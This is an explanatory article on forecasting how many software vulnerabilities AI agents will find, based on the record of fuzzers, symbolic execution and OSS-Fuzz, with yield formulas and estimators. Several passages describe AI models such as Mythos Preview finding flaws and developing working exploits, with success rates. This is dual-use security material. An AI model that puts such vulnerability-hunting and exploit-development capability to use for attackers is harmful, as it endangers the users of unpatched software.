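# Forecasting AI vulnerability discovery from the track record of automated bug-finding tools

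## What is being forecast, and from which tools?

Automated vulnerability discovery is the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Its best-known tool is the fuzzer, a program that feeds many generated inputs to another program and records which ones make it fail. Researchers have built tools called fuzzers since 1990. Later systems also try to exploit the flaws they find, and in 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA had such systems compete in its Cyber Grand Challenge. Since 2024, language-model agents have also reported flaws in real software. A language-model agent is a large language model that plans and carries out a task with tools, for instance by reading source code and then testing a suspected flaw.

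There are decades of data on what the older tools found, how quickly new finds became rarer and what the search cost. The question is how far those data apply to AI. Given what fuzzers and automated exploitation systems found per unit of effort, how many vulnerabilities should we expect AI to find next year, and at what cost?

"How many" here means yield, the number of distinct, confirmed vulnerabilities that a given effort finds. The price is the cost per confirmed finding, which is the total spent on the search, including failed runs and checking, divided by the number of confirmed vulnerabilities. Leaving out the failed runs makes a search look much cheaper than it was. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs in which an Anthropic model searched the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found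 the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be, and the thousand runs together cost just under $20,000. They also produced several dozen other findings, so the search cost some hundreds of dollars per finding, not counting the cost of human checking.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and records

A bug is any mistake in a program, such as one that makes a calendar print the wrong weekday. A vulnerability is a bug that someone could use to make a system do what it should not, such as a login page that accepts an empty password. An unchanged bug can become a vulnerability when the code around it changes. FFmpeg, a widely used video library, contained a numbering mistake from 2003 that became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the surrounding code. Mythos Preview found it sixteen years later.

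An exploit is a working input or program that uses a vulnerability to do something unauthorised, such as a web page that runs the attacker's code on a visitor's computer. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about. It becomes an N-day once they publish a fix, but it stays dangerous on any machine without the fix.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is a public catalogue entry for one disclosed vulnerability. CVE-2026-31419, for example, covers a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code. Only authorised issuers may publish records. Many are software makers cataloguing vulnerabilities in their own products, while others are researchers, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties. Their rulebook, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability,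 or a breach of a security policy, before a flaw counts as a vulnerability.

### One flaw, many counts

Suppose an image library reads a width and a height from each file, multiplies them and reserves that much memory. If the values are very large, the multiplication overflows, the library reserves too little memory, and the picture data spill into neighbouring memory. A fuzzer runs over a weekend and saves 300 files that crash the library. The crashes fall into four groups according to where the program failed. An engineer traces the four groups to two bugs, the overflow and a mistake in a debugging option. Only the overflow is a vulnerability, because no outsider can reach the debugging option. A press release could accurately report the result as 300 crashes, four groups of crashes, two bugs or one vulnerability.

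The engineer reports the flaw to the library's maintainers. By custom, they have a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to release a fix before the details become public, though they may miss that deadline. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model systems in vulnerability research, found that 71% of reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects, were fixed within 90 days. Of 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent directly to outside maintainers, 5% had a fix by November 2026. The two programmes differ in targets, severity and age, so the gap is weak evidence about the tools themselves, but it does show that there can be far fewer fixes than reports.

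The CVE rules for publishing vulnerabilities count the bad multiplication and the memory spill as one vulnerability, because the spill cannot happen without the bad multiplication. Fifty photo apps that ship the library share one identifier, but they should get fifty if each app's programmers made the same mistake in their own code. An issuer should assign the identifier whether or not a fix exists, and must publish the record within 72 hours of disclosing the identifier. Some issuers publish late, and the CVE Program calls an identifier "Reserved but Public" when people already cite it but its record is still missing.

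A flaw in a product that was never released to the public should get no identifier. This rule matters for forecasting because a company could use a very good AI system to find hundreds of vulnerabilities in its code before the first release and add none to the catalogue.

The gaps are just as wide in real projects. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, report around 200 unique crashes in the Linux kernel from searches that used language models. A little over 20 of these bugs had CVE numbers at the time of writing, and the team was still disclosing the rest. A yield curve, which plots cumulative finds against effort, would be about ten times higher if it counted crashes instead of CVEs.

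### How the tools search

A fuzzer starts from a few valid inputs, such as image files, and changes them at random by flipping a bit, deleting a block or repeating a field. Most modern fuzzers also track which parts of the program each input reaches. An input that reaches new code goes back into the pool to be changed again, so the search gets deeper into the program. Sanitizers, which are extra checks compiled into the program, stop it at the first illegal memory access and turn silent corruption into a visible crash. Fuzzing needs no understanding of the code and can test enormous numbers of inputs, though each further bug tends to take more inputs to find than the last. It can also miss some kinds of bug. The Linux flaw behind CVE-2026-31419 occurs only when two threads collide within a tiny window, and the fuzzer detects no new code until they do. The flaw survived continuous fuzzing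 from January 2022 to March 2026, until Bajaj and colleagues found it.

Symbolic execution treats a program's input as an unknown, follows a path through the program and collects the conditions that the input must meet to stay on that path. A constraint solver then computes an input that meets them. If a program continues only when a four-byte field equals one particular number, a blind guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries, whereas the solver returns the number. Symbolic execution is precise but scales badly, because every branch can double the number of paths, and forty independent branches already allow about a trillion. Many systems use it to get a fuzzer past the checks where the fuzzer is stuck.

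A language-model agent works more like a human auditor. In the set-up of Carlini and colleagues, the model first ranks every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies then each take a file, starting with the highest-ranked. Each copy reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what might go wrong, and runs the program to test it, repeating these steps until it either reports a bug with a proof or states that it found nothing. A last copy reviews the finished report and judges whether the bug is real and important enough to pursue. The agent can also take into account what the code is supposed to do. Its characteristic failure is a plausible report of a flaw that does not exist, so its costs depend heavily on precision, the share of reported findings that prove real.

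In practice, people combine these tools. For the Linux collision, an agent identified the related functions and directed a fuzzer to focus on them, and the fuzzer produced the crash. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system that pairs agents with fuzzers throughout. The system found 36 of 40 flaws from the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the 2025 successor to the earlier contest. Claude Code, a general coding agent, found 26.

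### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates vulnerability discovery, which means finding a weakness, from exploit development, which means using a known weakness to do something unauthorised. An attacker needs both, but exploit development is often much harder. A memory error may give an attacker access to only a few bytes in an inconvenient location, and modern systems randomise their memory layout and terminate misbehaving programs to prevent attackers from using those bytes.

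A model can be much better at finding bugs than at exploiting them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs, and every one was real. Yet when Carlini and colleagues had it turn its Firefox finds into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, accordingly treat exploit development as a separate ability to measure. Even Mythos Preview could not build a functional exploit for a memory flaw it found in a virtual-machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers apart. The agent that Bajaj and colleagues used diagnosed the Linux collision in several hours, then spent two days failing to get round one of the kernel's defences, until a human expert supplied a trick from an unrelated part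 of the networking code.

The historical data therefore also divide into discovery and exploit development. Fuzzers provide evidence about discovery, since a fuzzer stops at the crash. The precedent for exploit development is automated exploitation systems, which try to turn a flaw into a working exploit without human help. Better exploit development can also reduce the time people spend checking whether reported flaws are real, because a working exploit is about the best proof. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's lower rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits.

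### Exist, found, published, attacked

"The number of vulnerabilities" can mean the number that exist, that someone has found, that are public, or that attackers use. Forecasts easily shift from one of these counts to another.

Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities exist. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for vulnerability discovery, starts from the problem that no one can list all the flaws in a codebase, so a tool's score against the known ones is biased. Lbath and colleagues grade systems by precision for much the same reason, because people can check the flaws a system reports but not how many it missed. Tools can therefore keep finding new flaws whether few remain or most are still undiscovered.

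The number of vulnerabilities found depends on effort as well as ability, and many findings stay private. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of more than 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found because these had not yet been fixed. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview published a much larger number of serious flaws that spring, but they also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on searching. Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found the same flaws with the same money.

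Published vulnerabilities are the easiest to count, which is probably why so many forecasts use them. CVE records more than doubled in 2026. Lbath and colleagues found that only 2.4 to 2.8% of each quarter's records that year credit an AI system. Most records do not mention any tool, so these figures are a lower bound, and AI's true share of the rise is unknown.

The usual source of data on attacks is the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities maintained by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. For flaws listed there within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay before listing has been two to five days in every year since 2022, with no trend, even as CVE publication surged. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have absorbed more findings, and more severe ones, at an unchanged pace, or that attackers may not yet be using the new tools at scale or in ways that the catalogues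 capture. The records are not yet enough to distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, a forecast of vulnerability records is a poor substitute for a forecast of attacks.

### Choosing the past to extrapolate from

A baseline forecast assumes that a past pattern will continue. Even if it turns out to be wrong, it is useful as a comparison for identifying surprises. The past cases that supply the pattern are called the reference class, and the forecaster has to choose them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose remarks appear in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), used the example of a film director, where a forecaster could look at the director's own earlier films or at similar films by other people. Kahneman thought there was no single answer. On this view, it is sensible to try several classes and think harder if they disagree.

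The possible precedents for AI vulnerability discovery lead to very different forecasts. Carlini and colleagues use the arrival of new fuzzers as a precedent. People feared that large-scale fuzzing would help attackers, and for a time it did, but fuzzers then became a routine part of defence. Lbath and colleagues base a scenario on how finds changed after fuzzing and code audits first arrived. In that scenario, the monthly count of vulnerability records that credit AI rises to a peak and then halves every 10 to 24 months. A year after the peak, the count would be roughly 44 to 71% of its maximum.

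Using "all bug-finding tools" as the reference class gives a less dramatic forecast, with only a small increase next year. This class includes static analysers, which examine code without running it, and every other scanner that security teams have bought over the years. Most of these tools barely changed vulnerability totals when they arrived. The number of records that software makers issue for their own products grew by a factor of at most 1.3 in any year from 2019 to 2025.

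Using "AI models" as the class leads to a forecast of rapid growth. Records that credit an AI system grew 8.8-fold a year between July 2025 and September 2026 (95% interval 5.3 to 14.8). At that rate, the 2,290 such records from January to October 2026 would grow to about 20,000 in the same months of 2027. The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* predicts an even more abrupt change, a "step function" in exploit development rather than gradual change.

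With fuzzers, each new find costs more once the easy ones are gone, whereas with AI models the same work gets cheaper over time. Lbath and colleagues project that the cost of a validated finding will eventually fall by a factor of 4.7 each year. They take this rate from Epoch AI, which measured it for AI performance in general. At that rate, a $500 finding would cost about $106 a year later.

The case for using fuzzers as the reference class is that agents search much of the same code, often for the same memory errors, and report to the same overworked maintainers. The case against it is that developers replace models every few months, whereas a fuzzer improves slowly once it is in service, and that agents find flaws fuzzers are badly placed to hit. Bajaj and colleagues found a reversed size check in XNU, the kernel of Apple's operating systems, that had shipped in September 2023. A reader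 who knows what to look for can spot it at once, but a fuzzer would have needed a purpose-built test program that varied several sizes together. If agents can reach a stock of flaws that fuzzing never depleted, the fuzzers' curve is the wrong starting point. Hybrids like *FuzzingBrain V2* belong to both classes.

A more obvious weakness of the AI class is that it rests on little more than a year of growth from a tiny base. A second year of 8.8-fold growth would bring about 177,000 AI-credited records in the first ten months of 2028, roughly twice as many as the whole catalogue added in the same months of 2026. Growth that fast has to slow eventually, and fuzzing offers the longest record of how it slows.

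## Why does each further bug cost a fuzzer more than the last?

A fuzzer finds new bugs more slowly over time because the easy ones turn up first. If it tries a thousand inputs a second, it needs about ten seconds to hit a bug that one input in ten thousand triggers, but about four months to hit one that only one input in ten billion triggers. The longer the fuzzer runs, the rarer the inputs that trigger the remaining bugs. The slowdown follows a curve that we can derive from simple probability.

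### The yield formula

Microsoft Research's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* (2014) derives the curve for a simple case, in which the program and the fuzzer stay the same throughout and no input depends on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a random input triggers a certain bug with probability p. The input misses the bug with probability 1 − p, and N inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The fuzzer has therefore found the bug after N inputs with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. A program contains many bugs, each with its own probability p_i, and adding up their chances gives the expected yield:

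expected yield after N inputs = sum over all bugs i of [1 − (1 − p_i)^N]

If one input in a million triggers a bug, the fuzzer has a 9.5% chance of having found it after 100,000 inputs, 63% after a million and 99.995% after ten million. More generally, if each input triggers a bug with probability p, the fuzzer takes roughly 1/p inputs to find it. The chance that it has found the bug rises from 10% to 90% as the number of inputs grows about 22-fold, or four and a half doublings.

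Whatever the probability of triggering each bug, each input adds on average slightly fewer new bugs than the one before. So if a search starts finding more new bugs per input than it used to, and luck is not the reason, then the program, the fuzzer or the definition of a bug has changed.

How fast a fuzzer's yield falls depends on how much the bugs differ in how likely an input is to trigger them. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, each triggered by one input in a million. The fuzzer finds about 63 in the first million inputs, 23 in the second million and 9 in the third. After ten million it has found practically all of them, which rarely happens in real fuzzing.

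The simplest way to spread bugs evenly on a logarithmic scale is to have one at each power of ten, from a probability of one in a thousand per input down to one in a trillion. The expected yield is then 2.7 bugs after 100,000 inputs, 3.7 after a million and 4.7 after ten million. Running ten times as many inputs makes each bug as likely to be found as the next most probable bug was before, which raises the expected total by one. Going from 2.7 to 3.7 bugs therefore takes 900,000 more inputs, and reaching 4.7 takes another nine million.

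The same holds for doublings. Let there be c bugs for each halving of p. Going from N to 2N inputs then adds

(c / ln 2) × ∫ (e^(−pN) − e^(−2pN)) dp/p

bugs, using the approximation that (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. The integral equals ln 2 for every N, so each doubling adds c bugs, for as long as the even spread lasts. It follows that the next bug costs about 0.69 × N/c inputs when c is large, and exactly N inputs when c is 1. Its price is proportional to everything already spent. With one bug per doubling, each further bug costs as much as all the searching before it.

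In a talk at the event It Will Never Work in Theory, the fuzzing researcher Marcel Böhme used graphs to explain why each further bug takes more effort to find. The graphs plot bugs found against doublings of effort. With a single bug, the curve is flat, rises briefly and then flattens again. With ten bugs it looks like an uneven staircase, and with many more the steps merge into a nearly straight line.

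### The measurements on almost 300 programs

The formula does not require real bugs to be spread in this way, so Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, looked for the straight line in real software. They ran LibFuzzer, a fuzzer from Google, on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz for six hours each, with four repetitions. They removed the projects' own starting inputs because LibFuzzer often stopped making progress early when it used them. They also ran LibFuzzer twenty times, for six hours each time, on each of 25 programs that Google uses to compare fuzzers, each with a known vulnerability. They ran AFL, another widely used fuzzer, on six more programs for 96 hours each, except for the XML library libxml2, which they tested for 90 days. The experiments took over four years of processor time in total.

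Böhme and Falk simulated the effect of adding machines by dividing every time stamp in the record of a fuzzing run by the number of machines. A six-hour run on one machine therefore represents a 45-minute run on eight.

"Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery" (Böhme and Falk, 2020) derives two laws from its results. The time needed to find the same bugs falls in proportion to the number of machines, so twice the machines find them in half the time. Finding more bugs in the same time, however, takes exponentially more machines. A team might need to double its machines for each additional bug it wants to find within 24 hours.

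The rescaling guarantees that more machines find the same bugs proportionally faster. LibFuzzer took almost six hours on one machine to crash 166 test runs and under a minute on 512 simulated machines, but the second figure is just the first divided by 512. The increasing effort needed to find each further bug is a real finding, because discoveries in the original runs could have followed any pattern over time.

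To test it, Böhme and Falk plotted the additional finds against the logarithm of the number of machines and fitted a straight line. The line accounted for 98.8% of the variation (R²) in the number of OSS-Fuzz runs that crashed and 99.6% in the number of code branches the fuzzer reached. For the known vulnerabilities, it accounted for 98.6% in simulated one-minute searches and 97.3% in eight-minute ones.

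The results for AFL are less regular. Böhme and Falk counted the inputs AFL kept as interesting, and for three of the six programs this number rose in a nearly straight line. For the other three, returns fell even faster. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 simulated machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. By contrast, coverage of libxml2 rose suddenly, and a single line could not fit it. The three-month run showed two straight stretches, each with an R² above 99%. A forecast based on the first stretch would have been too low.

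Böhme and Falk also tried to reproduce the line with simulated bugs, drawing each bug's difficulty evenly from a range of 32 doublings. With a thousand bugs, or about 31 per doubling, the simulated yield was nearly straight, but with a single bug it was S-shaped. They present this as an explanation, not a proof. The law fails if all bugs are equally hard or only one is left.

In their main example, Google's fuzzers, which were running on 25,000 machines, have found nothing new for a month. Google rents a hundred times as many machines, 2.5 million, finds five critical bugs in another month and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would now need 250 million machines to find five more in a month, and even then might find fewer.

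Whether this rising cost protects defenders depends on how much each side is willing to pay. Microsoft Research gives a stopping rule for a software maker, which is to fuzz until finding and handling the next bug costs more than the expected cost of leaving it. That expected cost is the cost of responding to a vulnerability multiplied by the chance that somebody else finds or exploits it. Suppose it is $50,000 and each doubling of effort finds one bug. The maker should stop after spending about $50,000. An attacker for whom a bug is worth $1 million can keep going until they have spent about $1 million. That is 4.3 more doublings, so the attacker can expect to find about four bugs that the maker left. Four is a small number given that a bug is worth twenty times as much to the attacker, but it may be enough.

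### What the laws leave out

The evidence is thinnest for vulnerabilities, which matter most here. Only 25 of the programs had known vulnerabilities, and the runs never found two of these, in the libraries HarfBuzz and Little CMS. In the simulated eight-minute searches, going from one machine to 32 added only about four vulnerabilities. Most of the data concern code coverage, but a fuzzer can reach a line of code without triggering a bug in it. LibFuzzer also stops at its first crash, so each run could contribute at most one.

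The simulation also makes every useful input that one machine finds immediately available to all the others. Böhme and Falk tested how much this matters by running fuzzers side by side. Without a shared pool of inputs, 32 fuzzers guided by code coverage did little better than 32 without that guidance. So real machines would find even less than the law implies.

The most important restriction on this result is that it assumes the same fuzzer and the same target. When a hundred machines all work on one heavily fuzzed library, the computation needed for each further bug grows exponentially. If each machine instead takes a program that nobody has ever fuzzed, it starts where bugs are still easy to find. One practitioner whom Böhme and Falk quote concluded that fuzzing everything a little is a lucrative way to pick up the easy bugs. A forecast for the whole software industry therefore depends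 a great deal on how much code has not yet been fuzzed, and developers write more every day.

A tool that works ten times faster may find only a few more bugs in a day, and so look barely better. Böhme and Falk therefore recommend comparing how long each tool takes to find the same bugs.

### Estimating the chance of something new

A team in the middle of a search doesn't know the probabilities in the formula, but it can still estimate how likely the next input is to reveal something new. The Good-Turing estimate of that chance is the number of things seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs tried. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on the German navy's Enigma machine. It works because a past input revealed something no other input did only if it produced one of the things seen once. The share of past inputs that did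 so is a fair guess at the chance that the next one will too.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) bases a theory of software testing on ecological surveys, in which an ecologist catches insects in a rain forest, sorts them into species and estimates how many species are still missing from the collection. Each program input corresponds to a caught insect, and its species is whatever the tester cares about, such as the bug it triggers or its path through the program. The theory's central hypothesis is that the rare species already found provide almost all the available information about those not yet found.

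Böhme's example is a week-long run of AFL on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. AFL never crashed it, so the species here are paths. After twelve hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had taken 447 paths exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives a chance of about seven in a million that the next input finds a new path, or one new path per 142,000 inputs. Twelve hours later, AFL had tried 124.8 million inputs and only 95 paths had been taken exactly once, so a new path would take 1.3 million inputs. The expected wait for a new path had grown from a minute and a half to a quarter of an hour.

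Estimating the total number of paths is harder. Ecologists often use a formula called Chao1, which estimates the number of unseen species as the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. At twelve hours, this gives a total of about 6,370 paths in Böhme's example, which is much too high. At 24 hours it gives about 5,200, which is too low, since AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, still describe estimating the greatest coverage a fuzzer can reach as an open problem, and note that existing estimates tend to be too low.

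The Good-Turing estimate can be far too high when one input reaches many new pieces of code at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give the example of an imaginary program in which the hundredth input enters a neglected area and reaches over a thousand new pieces. The number of pieces seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 gives an impossible probability of 10.21. They propose counting the inputs that reach a piece seen only once, rather than the pieces themselves. Three inputs do, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this correction cut the typical error to a fifth of what it was. A tester who used the old estimate to decide when to stop would waste seven times as much time as one who used the corrected estimate.

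That error makes the fuzzer look too promising, but learning can have the opposite effect. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that a fuzzer that learns from code coverage becomes more likely to hit a particular bug as the search goes on. An estimate based on past inputs misses this increase.

Better statistics help only modestly. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used a genetic algorithm to search for better estimators. The best ones it found had a mean squared error roughly 80% of Good-Turing's.

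### How far ahead can one forecast?

In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a second trip would yield. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, separates this question from the question of how many species exist. Forecasting bug discovery similarly requires only an estimate of how many bugs will be found, which is easier to make than an estimate of how many exist.

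Without assumptions about how common the species are, the classical method works only for a second trip up to as long as the first. In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) showed how to predict further, up to a multiple of the first trip that grows with the logarithm of the sample size, and proved that no method can do better in general. Going from a billion inputs to a trillion raises that multiple by only a third.

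Forecasting further requires an assumption about the rare species. Eriksson assumes that they follow a power law, so the forecast needs only one number, α, the share of known species seen exactly once. If the total effort becomes k times as large, the number of known species grows by a factor of k^α. For Böhme's counts after one day, α is just under 0.02, which predicts about 200 more paths in the rest of the week. AFL found about 300. That is a reasonable forecast for one program and a fuzzer that learns, though a defender would prefer an overestimate.

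In 2024 Liyanage, Lee and colleagues tested forecasts on five programs in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, with thirty week-long runs of AFL++, a successor to AFL, for each program. They found that the rate of new coverage falls roughly along a straight line when plotted against time with both axes logarithmic. They extended that line to predict the rate as far as three times the length of the run so far. For four of the five programs, their error was at most a tenth of the standard ecological method's.

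Long forecasts depend heavily on the slope of such a line. At a slope of exactly −1, each doubling of effort adds the same number of bugs, as in Böhme and Falk's law. If the line is shallower, each doubling adds more than the last, and if it is steeper, the total approaches a ceiling. Slopes of −0.8 and −1.2 are hard to tell apart in noisy data. Their forecasts differ by only about 15% for one doubling of effort, but by a factor of 2.5 for a hundredfold increase.

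### What a flat curve leaves open

Many testers have taken a flat yield curve as a sign that they are done. The security researcher Charlie Miller, who fuzzed four products with five lines of Python in 2010, used this rule but admitted he had no theory of when the curves would flatten. In 2008, a Microsoft team ran one fuzzer for 27 million inputs without its curve flattening.

Microsoft Research shows that even a curve that does level off can be misleading. Suppose a program has 10 bugs that one input in a million triggers (p = 10^−6) and 100 bugs that one input in ten billion triggers (p = 10^−10). The formula gives these expected finds:

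| Inputs | Of the 10 easier bugs | Of the 100 harder bugs | Of the 100 harder bugs, with a new tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.3 | 0.01 | 9.5 |
| 10 million | 10.0 | 0.1 | 63 |
| 100 million | 10.0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 10.0 | 9.5 | 100 |
| 10 billion | 10.0 | 63 | 100 |

After ten million inputs, the tester has found the 10 easier bugs and almost certainly nothing else. The last five million inputs found about a tenth of a bug on average. The curve of bugs found now looks flat, so anyone who extends it will conclude that the program had 10 bugs, when it had 110.

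The tester cannot rely on the Good-Turing estimate here. The chance that the next input triggers a new bug is now about one in a hundred million, and the estimate is right on average. But in nine runs out of ten the tester has seen none of the harder bugs, so no bug has been seen exactly once and the estimate is essentially zero. Even a perfect estimate would not show how many bugs remain, because a hundred bugs at one in ten billion each give the same chance as ten thousand bugs at one in a trillion each.

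Microsoft Research says one cannot predict how many bugs a fuzzer would find if it ran forever, because however long it has run, there may be another group of bugs too rare for it to have found any of them. Only short- or medium-term forecasts are possible.

Coverage can also jump unexpectedly within a single run. Ten minutes into fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, AFL had covered 70.5% of the code, and Böhme's method predicted that it would reach 71.7% in another five minutes. It reached 83.3%, because it had found something that opened up a new part of the program. The earlier counts had contained no sign of this.

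### A new tool starts a new curve

Microsoft Research argues that the probabilities in the formula depend more on the fuzzer than on the program. A company can run a sophisticated fuzzer on many millions of inputs until it finds no more bugs, and the next day somebody with a five-line script can find many good ones. That would be hard to explain if each bug were equally difficult for every fuzzer to find.

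Böhme's talk at It Will Never Work in Theory gives the example of a program that crashes if its four-character input is "bad!". A fuzzer that picks all four characters at random needs about 4 billion tries to find the crash. One that starts from "bad?" and changes one character at a time needs about a thousand. One that starts from a random input but keeps each change that reaches new code needs about 10,000. The probability that an input triggers the same bug therefore differs by a factor of up to 4 million, depending on how the fuzzer generates inputs.

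The last column of the table shows how such a change affects a yield curve. Suppose a new tool raises the chance that an input triggers each of the 100 harder bugs from one in ten billion to one in ten million (p = 10^−7). With the same ten million inputs, it finds about 63 of them. The old tool would need a thousand times as many inputs to find as many.

A new tool reduces the number of inputs needed to find the next bug just as sharply. After ten million inputs, the old tool needs about 100 million more to find its next bug. The new tool needs about 100,000 to find its first, as the old tool did. Even if each of the new tool's inputs costs a hundred times as much to run, finding its first bug costs a tenth as much as finding the old tool's next one. If each input costs a thousand times as much, the new tool has no advantage.

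The new tool's curve also flattens. The tool finds 63 of the harder bugs with its first ten million inputs, 23 with the next ten million and 9 with the ten million after that. Someone could easily conclude from its early results that the yield will stay high, just as someone could conclude from the old tool's late results that the program was free of bugs. A forecaster who fits one line through both tools' results will be wrong about each.

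Running the same fuzzer on faster machines makes every bug proportionally easier to find, so it only moves the search further along the old curve. If the bugs are evenly spread, a thousandfold speed-up amounts to about ten doublings, each with the same modest gain. A tool starts a new curve when it changes which bugs are easy to find. Practitioners told Böhme and Falk much the same. One of them, Cornelius Aschermann, noted that better ways of changing inputs can reduce the effort needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. This is also why Microsoft Research expects twelve different fuzzers running for a month to find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year.

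A forecaster cannot tell from the old tool's curve how many bugs will be easy for a new tool to find, and has to learn that from the new tool's results. The best early sign that the new tool searches differently is that it finds a bug the old one kept missing, like the Linux flaw that survived four years of continuous fuzzing. If it mostly finds bugs that the old tool was about to reach, it is probably just doing the same search faster.

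## What have fuzzers found since 1990, and at what cost?

Böhme and Falk's law that new bugs take increasing amounts of machine time to find holds for one fuzzer and one unchanging program. In practice, developers rewrite the program, engineers improve the fuzzer, and users keep testing new programs with it. More than three decades of results show how far these changes have made up for the falling yield. The published results include many bug counts but very few figures for machine hours, so they are a better guide to yield than to the machine time required.

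### Random strings, SAGE and AFL

In 1990 Barton Miller and colleagues fed random strings to 88 Unix programs, in the study that gave fuzzing its name. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) puts the share that crashed at over 24%. Miller's group repeated the test several times, most recently in 2020, when 9 of 74 utilities on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on macOS crashed or hung. The test still broke 12 to 19% of the programs, even though it is simple and anyone could have run it during those thirty years. Many of the programs were new or rewritten, so the failures don't mean that old bugs had survived. The studies also give no yield curve, because they count a program once however many bugs it has.

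In 2008, Microsoft began running SAGE, a tool based on symbolic execution, around the clock on about a hundred machines. By the company's account, SAGE found roughly a third of the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7. Testers usually ran it last, so these were mostly bugs that the other tools had missed. Without the total number of bugs, however, we can't calculate the cost per bug or tell whether SAGE's yield later fell.

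The public record for AFL, which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, has a similar gap. Its best-known part is a long list of bugs that users chose to report, which leaves out the machine time they spent and the searches that found nothing. A forecaster can learn from the list that AFL works, but not how well. Forecasters have to turn to Google for dated counts from a large, continuous effort.

### The running totals of OSS-Fuzz

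Google built ClusterFuzz to fuzz Chrome on many machines at once. ClusterFuzz runs the fuzzers, discards duplicate crashes, files a report for each new bug and checks whether developers have fixed it. In 2016 Google opened the system to outside projects as OSS-Fuzz. Volunteers or maintainers write each project's harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. OSS-Fuzz then builds and fuzzes the current version of the project every day.

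Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page gives a running total that Google updates from time to time. The other rows in this table come from Böhme and Falk's 2020 paper, Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*, and researchers who collected the bug reports themselves.

| Date | Bugs | Vulnerabilities | Projects | Machines | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
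| Published 2020 | 11,000 | – | 160 | 25,000, Chrome included | Böhme and Falk |
| October 2020 | 23,907 reports of both kinds | – | 316 | – | Ding and Le Goues |
| February 2023 | 28,000 | 8,900 | 850 | – | Google |
| August 2023 | 36,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | – | Google |
| November 2024 | – | 11,000 | – | – | Infosecurity Magazine |
| January 2025 | 72,660 reports of both kinds | – | 1,288 | – | Shirai and colleagues |
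| May 2025 | 50,000 | 13,000 | 1,000 | – | Google |

The figures in the first row must predate their paper's publication, because *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) covers more than twice as many reports, collected by October 2020, from twice as many projects. Treating the first figure as a 2020 count would give an absurd growth rate between it and the second.

The definitions differ too. Google counts bugs that OSS-Fuzz helped to "identify and fix", whereas *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) began with every report, fixed or not. Of its 72,660 reports, 56,173 had the status "Fixed". *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) treats Google's two figures for May 2025 as separate, which gives a total of 63,000 fixes. That is reasonably close to the 56,173 from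 four months earlier. The "1,000 projects" in the last row is out of date.

Google seems to have published no new total for OSS-Fuzz since May 2025. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (February 2026), a study of OSS-Fuzz, repeats the May 2025 figures. In *From Finding to Fixing* (July 2026), Kilian and Ingram mention only "tens of thousands of bugs". The official totals therefore stop just before the period in which a forecaster would most like to compare fuzzers with AI.

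Up to that point, OSS-Fuzz had found vulnerabilities at a fairly steady rate. It averaged about 120 a month from its launch in December 2016 to February 2023, about 180 a month over the next half-year, and about 140 a month from then until May 2025. Google rounds its totals down, so the differences between these rates mean little.

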